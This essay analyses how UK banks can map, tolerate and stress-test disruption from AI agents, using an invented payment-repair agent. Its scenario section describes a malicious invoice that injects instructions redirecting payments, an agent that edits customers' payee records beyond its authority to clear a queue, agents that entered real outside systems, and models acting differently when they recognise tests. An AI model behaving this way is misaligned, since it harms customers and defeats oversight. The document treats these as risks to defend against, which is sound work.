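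In both cases the tier depends on which fallbacks the firm has kept. A map that records only what a service uses on a normal day would leave out the spare contact-centre staff and the old monitoring rules. These need their own entries, with someone responsible for keeping them usable.

The matrix is weaker on time. Suppose a bank can tolerate one day without a service and would need six weeks to test a replacement model. The replacement protects the bank if the provider announces that it will withdraw the model next year, but not if the provider has an outage tomorrow. The bank could still call the model substitutable and put it in Tier 2, because "acceptable" time has no fixed meaning. The map should record how long each alternative would take to bring into use, and the bank should rely on an alternative only for failures it can tolerate for that long.

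Shelby concedes that his classes are qualitative, and proposes a numerical score for the effort and time a substitution would take. Until that score exists, two careful teams could put the same agent in different tiers. He also accepts that a firm can count how many of its own services use a model provider but can't tell how many of its competitors use it, so he leaves the sector-wide assessment to the authorities.

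techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the technology industry's trade body, calls for financial firms to keep investing in dependency mapping and in planning for substitutes. It also calls for more transparency from technology providers, without which a bank's map will often stop at its direct supplier.

### An invented example: a payment-repair agent

In a hypothetical example, a bank's payment system holds payments with faulty details, such as a missing reference or an outdated bank code, until they are corrected. The bank uses an agent for this work. The agent repairs 40,000 held payments a day, averaging £1,200 each, or £48 million in total. It reads each payment, checks the customer's records and earlier payments to the same recipient, and either corrects and releases the payment or passes it to a member of staff. An outside provider supplies the model, which the bank accesses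 through a cloud platform.

Few UK firms are likely to have gone this far, since those in the October survey rarely used agents to initiate payments. But Breeden told the Treasury Committee that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

The important business service is making customers' payments. Repair is one link in its chain. The bank's dependency list might look like this:

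| Resource | What payment repair needs | What the bank could easily overlook |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who take the cases the agent passes on, and engineers who maintain it | Former repair staff who could do the work by hand |
| Processes | Rules for correcting, releasing and referring payments | The procedure for changing the agent's instructions |
| Technology | The held-payment queue, the payment system, the software that carries out the agent's steps, the model and the cloud platform | The login service that gives the agent access |
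| Facilities | The bank's offices and data centres | The cloud platform's data centres |
| Information | Customer records, past payments and current bank codes | The agent's instructions and the logs of its changes |
| Suppliers | The model provider and the cloud company | Companies on which the model provider itself relies |

The bank should record what the agent is able to change separately from what it is meant to change. The agent is meant to repair held payments, and the bank may allow it to change only certain fields. But if it uses the login that the repair staff once had, it may also be able to alter payments that the system never held. The agent could then disrupt the whole payments service, so the bank should narrow the agent's access before relying on it.

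The agent is highly critical because the held payments will not arrive without repair, and some of them will be wages or rent. Its substitutability is harder to judge. A second model on the same cloud platform would help if the first provider failed, but not if the platform did. Staff who could repair 4,000 payments a day by hand would leave 36,000 unrepaired, worth £43.2 million, and another 40,000 would arrive the next day. Fixed rules could perhaps deal with the simplest faults, such as outdated bank codes.

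The bank should therefore put the agent in Tier 1 until it has shown that staff, fixed rules or another model can do enough of the work within its impact tolerance. Shelby would not accept a fallback that is documented but untested. If the bank shows that a fallback works, the agent moves to Tier 2, where the bank must keep rehearsing the switch to it.

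## Impact tolerances when the service stays up but acts wrongly

A bank can see from its map which services would suffer if an agent failed. It then has to decide how much disruption is too much and, under the UK rules, record that limit as an impact tolerance. A limit in hours works well for an agent that stops, but if the agent keeps running and sends money to the wrong accounts, the bank also needs another measure.

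### The wording and purpose of a tolerance

The PRA defines an impact tolerance as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service". Firms must measure it by "a length of time in addition to any other relevant metrics". The FCA's definition starts almost identically, but adds that the tolerance reflects the point at which any further disruption could cause "intolerable harm to any one or more of the firm's clients", or put the financial system or the orderly running of markets at risk. Both definitions appear in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper by the three authorities.

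A firm sets its PRA tolerance at the point where further disruption would threaten its own safety and soundness. Insurers must also consider the protection of policyholders, and firms large enough to meet certain criteria must consider the stability of the UK financial system. If a service matters to both regulators, the firm needs a tolerance for each, though it may set both at the same point.

The two limits may be only hours apart in an outage, but they can be much further apart when an agent acts wrongly. If an agent sends one customer's house deposit to a stranger, that customer may suffer intolerable harm, and one such client is enough under the FCA's wording. A large bank could make the same mistake thousands of times before its soundness was in doubt. The FCA tolerance will therefore usually be the stricter one for agents that handle customers' affairs, though the PRA's could easily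 be stricter for agents that trade with the firm's own money.

### Why time is the compulsory measure

During the consultation, some firms objected that a compulsory time limit would turn tolerances into a compliance exercise. According to the Bank of England paper, the authorities kept the limit because it makes firms plan to keep a service going and gives tolerances some consistency across the industry. Time is also easy to measure during an incident, when nobody yet knows how many customers the firm has harmed.

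The limit can be a period, such as 24 hours, or a point in time, such as the end of the day. Firms must combine it with other measures where appropriate. The PRA suggests the volume or value of interrupted transactions, or a minimum percentage of normal capacity for a given period. The joint paper adds the level of customer complaints. The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market, suggests in its guidance *Indicators of Harm* (2025) combining the guidance's descriptions of harm to consumers with the percentage of customers or transactions affected.

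Tolerances also apply at peak times. This matters for agents because one with a steady error rate does twice as much damage per hour when payment volume doubles on payday.

Most of these measures count what a service has failed to do, so they miss an agent that pays the wrong person while running at full capacity and without interrupting a transaction. Complaints will eventually reveal the mistake, but only after customers have noticed it.

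The rules come closest to addressing this problem when they cover data integrity, meaning whether a firm's records and transactions are correct. The PRA tells firms to test for losses of integrity as well as availability, and states that a service with "insufficient integrity is not within the impact tolerance". It also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure the underlying data is right. A bank in this position should not rush to resume the service just to meet its time limit.

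So a bank can't argue that its payments service is within tolerance merely because it is running. But the PRA doesn't quantify "insufficient", and its sentence about integrity appears in its guidance on testing, separate from its guidance on choosing measures. A firm could set its tolerance at "24 hours" without ever deciding how many wrong payments would be too many. In the EU, DORA's criteria for classifying a technology incident include the number of clients affected and losses of data integrity, as well as duration. EU firms therefore have to consider more than duration, at least once they know that an incident has begun.

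### Risk appetite and recovery time objectives

A risk appetite is the amount of risk a firm will accept in pursuit of its business, and it usually takes likelihood into account. A bank might accept a two-day payments outage once in a century but not once in five years. When the same bank sets an impact tolerance, the PRA expects it to ignore how likely a disruption is and how often one occurs. The bank therefore can't justify a looser tolerance with evidence that an agent is right 99.9% of the time, although that evidence may be an excellent reason to use the agent.

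Leaving out frequency is sensible for outages, which have a beginning and an end, but awkward for an agent that makes a few mistakes every day. The payment-repair agent in the invented example repairs 40,000 held payments a day, averaging £1,200 each. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, it sends out 40 wrong payments a day. Over a year that is 14,600 payments worth about £17.5 million, though no single day looks like an incident.

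The staff who used to repair payments by hand made mistakes too, so a limit of zero errors isn't realistic. The bank could use its risk appetite to set the error rate it accepts in ordinary business, and treat a clear rise above that rate as the start of a disruption.

A recovery time objective is a target for how quickly a particular system must be restored. Firms set requirements for each resource so that the whole service can stay within its impact tolerance. If the payments service has a tolerance of 24 hours, the bank might require the agent to be back within four, leaving 20 hours to clear the queue. This assumes that somebody knows the agent has failed. If it has been making mistakes since Monday and nobody notices until Friday, engineers may be able to replace it in minutes, but four days of wrong payments will remain.

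A recovery point objective is more useful here. It limits how much recent data a firm may lose, and therefore how old its last good copy can be. After an agent makes a series of wrong repairs, the bank similarly needs to find the last point at which it can trust the agent's work.

### How a service can be available and wrong

Shelby illustrates silent degradation with a model that decides who gets credit. The lender moves into a new customer segment, and the applicants gradually come to differ from those the model was trained on. The model still scores every application on time, and every availability measure looks normal. But its scores become increasingly inaccurate for the new applicants, and the lender makes worse decisions.

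Engineers who run large computer networks already know a similar problem, called grey failure, in which a component neither works properly nor fails completely. Shelby thinks AI makes this the normal way to fail. That may be too strong, since model providers also have ordinary outages. But he is right that a firm won't find the problem by checking whether the model responds. It has to examine the model's inputs and check whether its outputs are correct.

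An agent can cause this kind of harm without degrading. Galletti (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks* that an agent may take an unexpected step while pursuing its goal. Staff may struggle to spot the resulting vulnerability in real time, and the problem can compound while the agent keeps working.

### Calculating the harm

A rough formula makes it easier to compare a wrong service with an unavailable one:

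Harm = volume × error rate × average loss × time to detection + cost of putting things right

Suppose the payment-repair agent starts to get 1% of its repairs wrong, perhaps after a change to the model, and the bank finds out after five days. The service has had no downtime, but the agent has made 400 wrong payments a day, or 2,000 in all. At an average of £1,200 each, they are worth £2.4 million.

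The £2.4 million is the value of the misdirected payments, and the final loss could be smaller. If the bank recovered three-quarters of the money, it would lose £600,000. But its customers might still have gone without wages or rent for a week, which an average loss in pounds measures poorly.

Correcting the errors could cost nearly as much. After an outage, the bank knows which payments are late, but after five days of bad repairs it has 200,000 completed payments and doesn't know which 2,000 are wrong. If an employee needs five minutes to check each payment, checking them all would take about 16,700 hours and cost about £500,000 at £30 an hour, before any compensation. Good records of what the agent changed could greatly reduce this cost, for example if they showed that all the mistakes involved one outdated bank code.

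The formula assumes a constant error rate, but the rate may change. If it rises evenly from zero to 1% over the five days, the agent makes half as many wrong payments as it would at a constant 1%. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because this agent looks at earlier payments to the same recipient and may use one wrong repair as evidence for the next. The time should run until the bank stops the agent, since noticing a problem doesn't end it.

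Even so, the formula is useful for deciding where to spend money. Halving the time it takes to detect errors reduces the direct loss as much as halving the error rate. A bank that rents its model from a provider can't do much to improve the model, but it can check the results more often.

The calculation also shows why a measure of capacity is not enough. Suppose the bank's tolerance requires the payments service to run at 90% of normal capacity or better. With a 1% error rate, the service would easily meet that tolerance even if the bank counted every wrong payment as lost capacity. If the service handles a large volume of payments, those errors could still affect many people.

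### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software can also do great damage in less time than any ordinary tolerance would allow for an outage. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, ran a faulty trading system for 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against Knight without the firm admitting or denying the findings.

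The faulty system was a router that split incoming orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. In the days before the incident, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and had not retested the old function afterwards.

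The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When orders with that switch set reached the eighth server, the old function started up again. It no longer had a working count to track when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute during the fault. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

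Knight had no outage. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, and the eighth kept running but sent too many orders. Knight would not have breached even a one-hour tolerance for downtime, although the losses left it with capital problems. PRA tolerances are supposed to prevent that kind of harm at the UK firms the PRA supervises.

Knight also had warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error with the old function, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display limits. Early detection would have helped only if somebody had known how to respond.

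According to the SEC, Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders that left it with the orders that had entered. Such a check does not require judging whether a trade is wise. Similarly, the bank in the payments example could confirm that repairing a missing reference has not changed the amount. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

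Knight's router was conventional software, and its mistake was crude enough for a simple count to catch, but each of an agent's mistakes may look like a reasonable decision. The Knight case is strong evidence that a running system can do enormous harm within a normal time tolerance, but weaker evidence about silent degradation, because Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong.

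### Setting a tolerance for correctness

Shelby proposes extending impact tolerances to correctness. A firm would decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before the firm treats it as having failed. The firm would then need ways to measure the inaccuracy and a threshold for switching to a fallback.

One way is drift monitoring, which compares the agent's current inputs and actions with its past ones. If 3% of repairs normally change an account number and the figure jumps to 9%, someone should investigate. The jump doesn't prove the agent is wrong, because another bank may have recently changed its account numbers.

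The firm can also give the agent test cases with known answers, which Shelby calls canary sets. For the payments bank, these could be old held payments whose correct repairs it has already confirmed, run in a copy of the system so that no money moves. The agent may handle the same case differently on different days, so passing a case once doesn't prove much.

A bank needs both input monitoring and test cases, because they catch different problems. If the provider changes the model but the incoming payments stay the same, input monitoring won't detect the change, but the test cases may reveal it at once. In Shelby's credit example, the applicants change while the model stays the same, so the model will keep passing tests based on the old customers, and only input monitoring will reveal the problem. The bank also has to keep adding recent cases to the test set.

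Shelby admits that this is harder when a firm reaches a model through a provider's interface, since the firm can't see inside the model and the version may change without notice. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents to the October survey named limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on using them. But a bank can still run test cases without knowing anything about a model's internals, and it can run them every day if it doesn't know when the model will change.

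The threshold should follow from the harm the bank is willing to tolerate. Suppose the payments bank decides it can accept at most 500 wrong payments, worth about £600,000, from one disruption. The time it has to notice and stop the agent then depends on the error rate. The table assumes that the agent works at a constant rate around the clock.

| Error rate | Wrong payments a day | Value a day | Time to reach 500 wrong payments |
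|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | £48,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1% | 400 | £480,000 | 30 hours |
| 10% | 4,000 | £4.8 million | 3 hours |

A 24-hour tolerance would be far too long at a 10% error rate and needlessly strict at 0.1%. The bank could instead set limits of 500 wrong payments per disruption and 24 hours of running at an error rate of 1% or higher. This tolerance still includes a length of time, so it fits the UK definition.

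The bank also has to decide when to start measuring a disruption. This matters little in an outage, which is usually discovered within minutes, but much more when the service degrades silently. If measurement started only on discovery, a bank that didn't monitor its agent would appear to recover faster than one that did. The PRA describes a limit on how long the service is disrupted, which most naturally includes the time before anyone notices. The bank may have to work out the starting point afterwards from its records.

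If the bank sets the threshold so low that it stops the agent at every odd result, it will cause the delays that its time tolerance is meant to limit. In the example, staff can repair only a tenth of the held payments by hand, so each day without the agent leaves the rest waiting. The bank has to set the two limits together, and a better fallback would let it be stricter about errors.

### Objections to correctness tolerances

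The UK rules already allow all of this, so a bank can set a limit on wrong payments without a new rule. Firms must use other measures alongside time where appropriate, and the PRA has said that a service without enough integrity is outside its tolerance.

But firms often do no more than the rules clearly ask for, and only around half of the firms in the full October survey reported ongoing monitoring. DIGIT gives similar figures for periodic system reviews and for leakage testing, which checks whether a system reveals confidential information. These figures don't show whether the gaps are in important business services or in office tools, where they would matter less. Still, a firm that doesn't monitor what its agent does to customers will struggle to know when the harm has reached the point the FCA considers intolerable.

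Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told a Singapore conference in 2025 that continuous monitoring is needed to detect drift, according to The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*. Guidance could go further and tell firms that a tolerance set only in hours is inadequate for a service in which an agent can act wrongly at scale. That would explain the existing words "other relevant metrics" without changing them.

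Another objection is that correctness belongs to model risk management, which banks use to check that their models are sound and that staff use them properly. The PRA issued principles on it for banks in 2023. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that these principles deliberately include factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on them in 2026. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants described the principles as a pragmatic way to enable responsible use of AI, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance.

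Model risk teams are probably the right people to measure an agent's errors. Shelby agrees that these teams already build the tools to detect drift, and wants resilience teams to share them. But measuring the errors doesn't determine how many wrong payments customers can bear, or what the bank will do once it turns the agent off. Those decisions concern the whole service. The model may not be at fault, since an agent with a good model will still make wrong repairs if its list of bank codes is out of date. Building two monitoring systems would be wasteful, but somebody has to connect the model team's error rate to the service's tolerance.

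The hardest objection to answer is that a bank can't enforce a limit on errors it has no way to count, and for many tasks nobody knows the right answer quickly. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay. When an agent wrongly rejects a customer's complaint, the bank may find out only if the customer appeals, and many won't.

The bank has partial solutions. Experienced staff can review a random sample of decisions, although they will sometimes disagree. The bank can watch for indirect signs, such as a rise in reversed payments or appeals. It can also check for mistakes it can recognise without knowing the right answer, such as two refunds for one transaction. None of these checks will reliably catch an agent that makes plausible but slightly worse judgements about who should get a loan.

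If the bank can't detect errors sooner, it can reduce the number of payments the agent handles. If wrong repairs came to light only after thirty days, then with an assumed error rate of 1% and the same limit of 500 wrong payments, the agent could handle about 1,670 payments a day, compared with 40,000 in the example. Few banks would want an agent limited to that volume. To give the agent more work, a bank has to find a faster way of checking the results or have people approve the payments before they go out.

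## Testing agents against severe but plausible scenarios

Once a bank has set a limit, such as 24 hours or 500 wrong payments, the UK rules require it to test regularly whether it can stay within that limit when something serious goes wrong. In these tests, the bank assumes that the agent has already stopped or gone wrong, and examines its own response.

### How scenario testing works

*SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, requires each firm to choose adverse circumstances that vary in nature, severity and duration. Its guidance lists five kinds of disruption to consider, each of which could involve the payment-repair agent in the invented example.

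| Disruption in the FCA's guidance | A version involving the agent |
|---|---|
| Someone or something corrupts, deletes or manipulates critical data | The agent writes wrong account numbers into customers' records |
| Facilities or key people are unavailable | The two engineers who understand the agent's instructions are both away |
| A critical third-party service is unavailable | The model provider has an outage |
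| Other market participants suffer a disruption | Another bank sends thousands of payments with faulty details |
| The firm loses some or all of its technology | The login service fails and the agent can't reach the queue |

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/21 has no list like the FCA's. It suggests that firms draw on past incidents and near misses, including in other industries and countries, and tells them to test for loss of integrity as well as availability. Data corruption is the only item on the FCA's list that clearly covers an agent that keeps working but acts wrongly. A firm that associates corrupted data with hackers and broken disks could easily overlook its own agent as a cause.

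The PRA suggests making a scenario more severe by removing more resources or different kinds of resource, or by keeping one unavailable for longer. A bank could first remove the model, then the cloud platform as well, then extend the outage from a day to a month. For a scenario in which the agent acts wrongly, the bank would have to increase something else, such as the error rate or the time before anyone notices.

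The PRA accepts paper-based assessments, simulations and tests on live systems. In a desktop exercise, the people who would handle the incident talk through a written scenario. This is inexpensive and safe, and may reveal that two managers each expect the other to decide when to turn the agent off. It can't show whether turning the agent off works, but a simulation can if the bank has a good copy of its payment system. In a live test, the bank switches the agent off and repairs real customers' payments some other way. The PRA warns that testing should not create a material risk of disruption, so a bank might start by testing with one held payment in twenty on a quiet morning.

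The PRA says that firms that change their operations more often should test more often. That could mean a lot of testing for a bank whose model provider releases a new version every few weeks.

The PRA wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances, so a firm can fail a test without breaking the rules. But since March 2025 firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Failing a test is evidence that a firm does not meet this requirement only if the scenario was plausible, which gives a firm with a bad result a reason to decide afterwards that it was not. It would be better for the firm to write down the pass mark, and why it considers the scenario plausible, before the test begins.

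The FCA requires a lessons-learned exercise after every test. The firm must fix the weaknesses it finds and then test again. The PRA expects a repair plan with dates, and wants firms to consider how much harm a disruption would do, how short the tolerance is, and how far the service is from meeting it. If the board accepts a scenario the firm could not withstand, it must be able to explain that decision to supervisors.

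### Four scenarios for an agent

The scenarios below use the invented bank whose agent repairs 40,000 held payments a day, averaging £1,200 each. The bank will tolerate a delay of up to 24 hours and up to 500 wrong payments from one disruption. These pass marks are illustrative, and a real bank would have to base its own on how much harm its customers could bear.

| Scenario | Trigger | What the bank measures | Pass mark |
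|---|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws the model | At 9 a.m. the provider announces that it will switch the model off at noon because of a security flaw | How long held payments wait, and how many the fallback gets wrong | For six weeks, no payment waits more than 24 hours, and no more than 500 in total go out wrong |
| An update changes the agent's behaviour | At 9 a.m. on Monday the provider installs a new version without notice, and the agent starts getting 1% of repairs wrong | Wrong payments before the bank stops the agent, and the time needed to trace them | The bank stops the agent before the 500th wrong payment and traces all of them within a day |
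| Malicious text redirects the agent | An invoice contains a sentence, disguised as an instruction from the bank, that gives a new account number for a supplier | Money sent to the attacker, and the time needed to stop the payments and find the victims | Payments to the attacker stop within an hour of the first warning, and the bank refunds every victim within a day |
| The agent exceeds its authority | The agent has to clear the queue by evening, and its login also allows it to edit customers' saved payee details | Records changed, and the time needed to cut off access and restore them | The bank cuts off access within 15 minutes of the first alert and restores every record within a day, while other payments continue |

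When the provider withdraws the model, the bank has three hours to prepare its fallback. Suppose the fallback starts at 6 p.m., when 10,000 payments are already waiting, and can repair 36,000 payments a day, 90% of the normal flow. A new payment then waits just under seven hours, well within the limit. But the queue grows by 4,000 payments a day, so after six and a half days a new payment has to wait 24 hours. The bank would pass an exercise that covered only the first two days. The scenario should therefore last as long as the bank would need to bring in a properly tested replacement, assumed here to be six weeks.

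It is reasonable to plan for a sudden withdrawal of service. UK Finance, summarising the Bank of England's July 2026 report on financial stability, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. Those firms might then all turn to the same backup provider, so a more severe test would give the bank only part of the capacity it expected.

After an unannounced update, the agent shows no visible sign of a fault. It replies as quickly as before but makes 400 wrong payments a day, so it reaches the limit at about 3 p.m. on Tuesday. To test its own response, the bank could plant wrong repairs at this rate in a copy of the system without telling the staff who monitor the agent. If they check 50 randomly chosen repairs a day, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one wrong repair that day. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%.

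One mistake in a sample of 300 is weak evidence of a problem, because an agent with a normal error rate of 0.1% would make at least one in about a quarter of such samples. The bank therefore has to decide in advance how many mistakes justify stopping the agent, and it probably also needs test cases with known answers.

The malicious invoice works because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and can mistake text in a document for an instruction. In this scenario, the agent redirects 60 payments worth £72,000 over two days. It checks each repair against earlier payments to the same recipient, so the first wrong repair makes later ones look correct. The first warning may come when the supplier asks customers why they have not paid.

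Sixty payments is far below the limit of 500, so the bank would pass on the count alone. This scenario has its own pass mark because intolerable harm to a single client is enough under the FCA's definition. The life insurer in the FSB's case study found a similar weakness in its agents.

In the scenario where the agent exceeds its authority, no attacker or new model is involved. The agent finds that many payments fail because customers' saved payee details are out of date, so it edits them. The queue shrinks, and the agent appears to be performing better than on any day in months. But some of the edits are wrong, and standing orders and mortgage payments that use the same records start going to the wrong accounts.

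A bank should not pass the test by telling the agent to stop, because the agent has already gone beyond one instruction. The bank has to cut off the agent's access. Restoring the records is harder, since some customers will have updated their own details in the meantime and restoring last night's copy would erase those changes. The bank needs a log that separates the agent's edits from everyone else's.

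### What "plausible" means without a loss history

Firms can draw on decades of losses from fires, floods and data-centre failures, but few banks have used agents for payments for even a year. If "plausible" meant "has already happened to a similar bank", a bank could rule out nearly every agent scenario.

The PRA's guidance supports a broader reading of "plausible", because it includes near misses and events in other industries as sources for scenarios. A bank can reasonably treat a scenario as plausible if each step has happened somewhere or the bank's own staff can make it happen in a copy of the system. If testers can redirect the agent with a doctored invoice, that scenario is plausible even if no criminal has tried it. Failing to reproduce a scenario is much weaker evidence that it is implausible, because an attacker may be more patient or inventive than the testers.

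Some of the missing evidence came in 2026, when agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered real outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) concluded that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups.

These incidents are good evidence that an agent exceeding its authority is a plausible scenario, and a scenario has to be plausible rather than likely. They don't show how often a payment agent would exceed its authority, because the developers were testing their agents' hacking skills, while a bank would give a payment agent a narrower task and fewer tools.

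They also show that a test can do harm. The PRA warns about disruption from tests that a firm deliberately runs on live systems, but the developers did not intend their tests to reach other companies. A bank testing an agent should therefore check that the copy of its system has no route to the real one, use logins that can't move money, and have someone outside the exercise who can shut it down.

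The largest US banks have begun planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe and are working out how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack (Madison Mills, 2026, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, Axios). They are also strengthening their defences against groups of agents (Crosman, 2026, *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms*). JPMorgan and other banks have taken steps to block agents from customers' accounts, although JPMorgan is also exploring secure ways for customers to connect the services they choose.

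The banks said they had seen no rogue agent activity, or evidence of a hack, affecting customers' money or accounts. But they have seen customers give their passwords to agents, some of which appear to have done things the customers did not ask for. Madison Mills distinguishes this from the attack on Hugging Face, as does David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it irresponsible to confuse user-authorised agents with cyber-attacks. Still, it resembles the scenario in which an agent exceeds its authority, except that the login belongs to a customer. Blocking outside agents would not address the risk from a bank's own agents.

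Banks seem more confident than their testing justifies. KPMG (2026) reports that over 90% of bank executives believe their bank would cope with a major AI disruption, but around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG has a reason to emphasise this gap because it sells advice on such matters, but a bank that has never run a test still has little basis for its confidence.

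### What 3,000 successful runs can prove

A bank could try to avoid the question of plausibility by showing that its agent almost never fails. But even if the payment-repair agent correctly repaired all 3,000 payments in a test, its true error rate could still be surprisingly high.

If the agent gets each payment wrong with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 correct repairs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.1%, which is called the 95% upper bound. If the true error rate were higher than that, a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the bound.

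For this bank, an error rate of 0.1% still means 40 wrong payments a day. The true rate may be much lower than this upper bound, but the test can't show that. A single mistake in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 63 wrong payments a day. To lower the bound to one wrong payment a day, the bank would need about 120,000 runs without a mistake. Checking them at five minutes each would take an employee 10,000 hours.

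Even the 0.1% bound depends on assumptions that agents tend to break, the most important being that the test results are independent. Suppose the bank picked 30 kinds of fault at random and tested 100 payments with each. If the agent always treats payments with the same fault in the same way, the bank has only 30 independent results, not 3,000. The upper bound is then about 9.5%, or 3,800 wrong payments a day.

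Errors with a shared cause also occur together. An average of 40 wrong payments a day could mean 40 every day, or none for 99 days and then 4,000 on the hundredth because a list of bank codes was out of date. In the second case, the agent would exceed the limit of 500 within three hours.

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that the bank tested. When the provider changes the model, or the bank changes the agent's instructions or tools, the earlier test runs become weaker evidence about the new version, and nobody knows how much weaker. To keep the same assurance, the bank would have to repeat the runs after each change.

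Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real work. A model can sometimes recognise a test from details such as old dates or invented names, and may then be more careful than usual. But an agent that treats its surroundings as unreal may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation when they entered real systems. More runs would not fix this, because every run would share the same bias. The bank could make its test cases harder to distinguish from real ones and compare the results with a sample of the agent's real work.

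Supporters of scenario testing can reply that this matters little to their method, which examines the firm's response to an assumed failure and so doesn't need to estimate its probability. The PRA does not expect firms to spend much time on the relative likelihood of incidents. If the bank learns that it can find and stop a bad update before the 500th wrong payment, that is useful whether such updates happen once a year or once a decade.

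This is a good reply, and it explains why scenario testing suits a technology with so little history, but the error rate still matters. The bank needs it to decide whether to use the agent at all, and needs some idea of how often failures will happen to know whether its response is sustainable. Recovering from a bad update within a day is impressive if it happens once a year, but intolerable if it happens every week. The response also depends on detecting failures, and the staff checking 50 or 300 repairs face the same sampling problem as the testers did.

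### Penetration tests and sector-wide exercises

In scenario testing, a bank assumes that an attack, such as a malicious invoice, has already fooled the agent. To find out whether such an attack would succeed, the bank needs people to try it.

In threat-led penetration testing, specialists first study which attackers might target a firm and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems, while only a few staff know about the exercise. The UK authorities use a version called CBEST with firms that matter to the financial system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) says in its annual report that it has shared the common findings with the industry so other firms can learn from them. Under DORA, EU authorities select firms that must undergo these tests at least every three years. The tests cover live systems behind critical or important functions, including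 systems that suppliers run.

These tests suit the malicious invoice well. Testers could send the bank a payment with hidden instructions and see whether the agent obeys, whether its login lets it do serious damage, and whether anyone notices. They could also find where an agent has excessive access, which makes it dangerous for the agent to exceed its authority. But a team imitating criminals has little reason to look for a provider's harmless-looking update, or for an agent that causes damage while trying to do its job. A test every three years could also miss many versions of the agent.

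The Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). UK Finance reports that the Bank has been considering AI scenarios for CBEST and a similar framework, STAR-FS, with an emphasis on incidents that hit many firms at once and leave less time to respond.

A single firm can't rehearse an incident of that kind alone. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran an industry-wide simulation of a disruption at a global cloud provider. The authorities also rehearse with each other. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) announced that the G7's group of cyber experts had completed a cross-border exercise in May.

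The Bank of England also runs a stress test of how operational disruption could spread through the financial system, which *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes as exploratory. The Bank invites large, systemically important firms in rotation, and they may decline. The 2026 test uses a cloud disruption aligned with October's simulation, and the Bank will publish its general findings in summer 2027.

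An earlier round is more relevant to agents that act wrongly. In 2022 the Bank asked providers and users of a retail payment system to model a disruption that damaged the integrity of data. One of the main findings was that firms should plan both to find another way to make the payments and to reduce the harm to customers, for instance by giving them credit. Credit would also help when an agent has sent someone's wages to the wrong account, because the customer needs money before the bank traces the payment.

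### The call for AI-specific stress tests

The Treasury Committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock. The Bank instead set out to add AI to its existing cyber and operational tests, and Breeden wrote that the Bank's scenario analysis would also inform system-wide exercises.

The operational part of that work will take place in the 2027 CORST. Business Quarter reports that it will include a scenario involving frontier AI and examine how firms and the sector respond and restore services. The authorities have also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. Firms appear to share the concern, since 88% of those that responded to the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

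Market-wide testing of AI agents is less certain. The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario tests how banks, investors and other firms affect each other under stress. AI turmoil was among the options for the next exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but in October the Bank had not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies but doesn't test what happens when firms' own AI systems act. The Bank is also studying simulated markets of trading agents, but this research is not yet a test for firms.

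The committee has therefore got part of what it wanted. Adding AI to existing tests is reasonable because firms already know how to run them. But these operational tests tend to focus on attackers and outages. The Bank's announced plans for 2027 concern cyber incidents and disrupted services, and may leave out cases where a bank's own agent sends payments to the wrong people.

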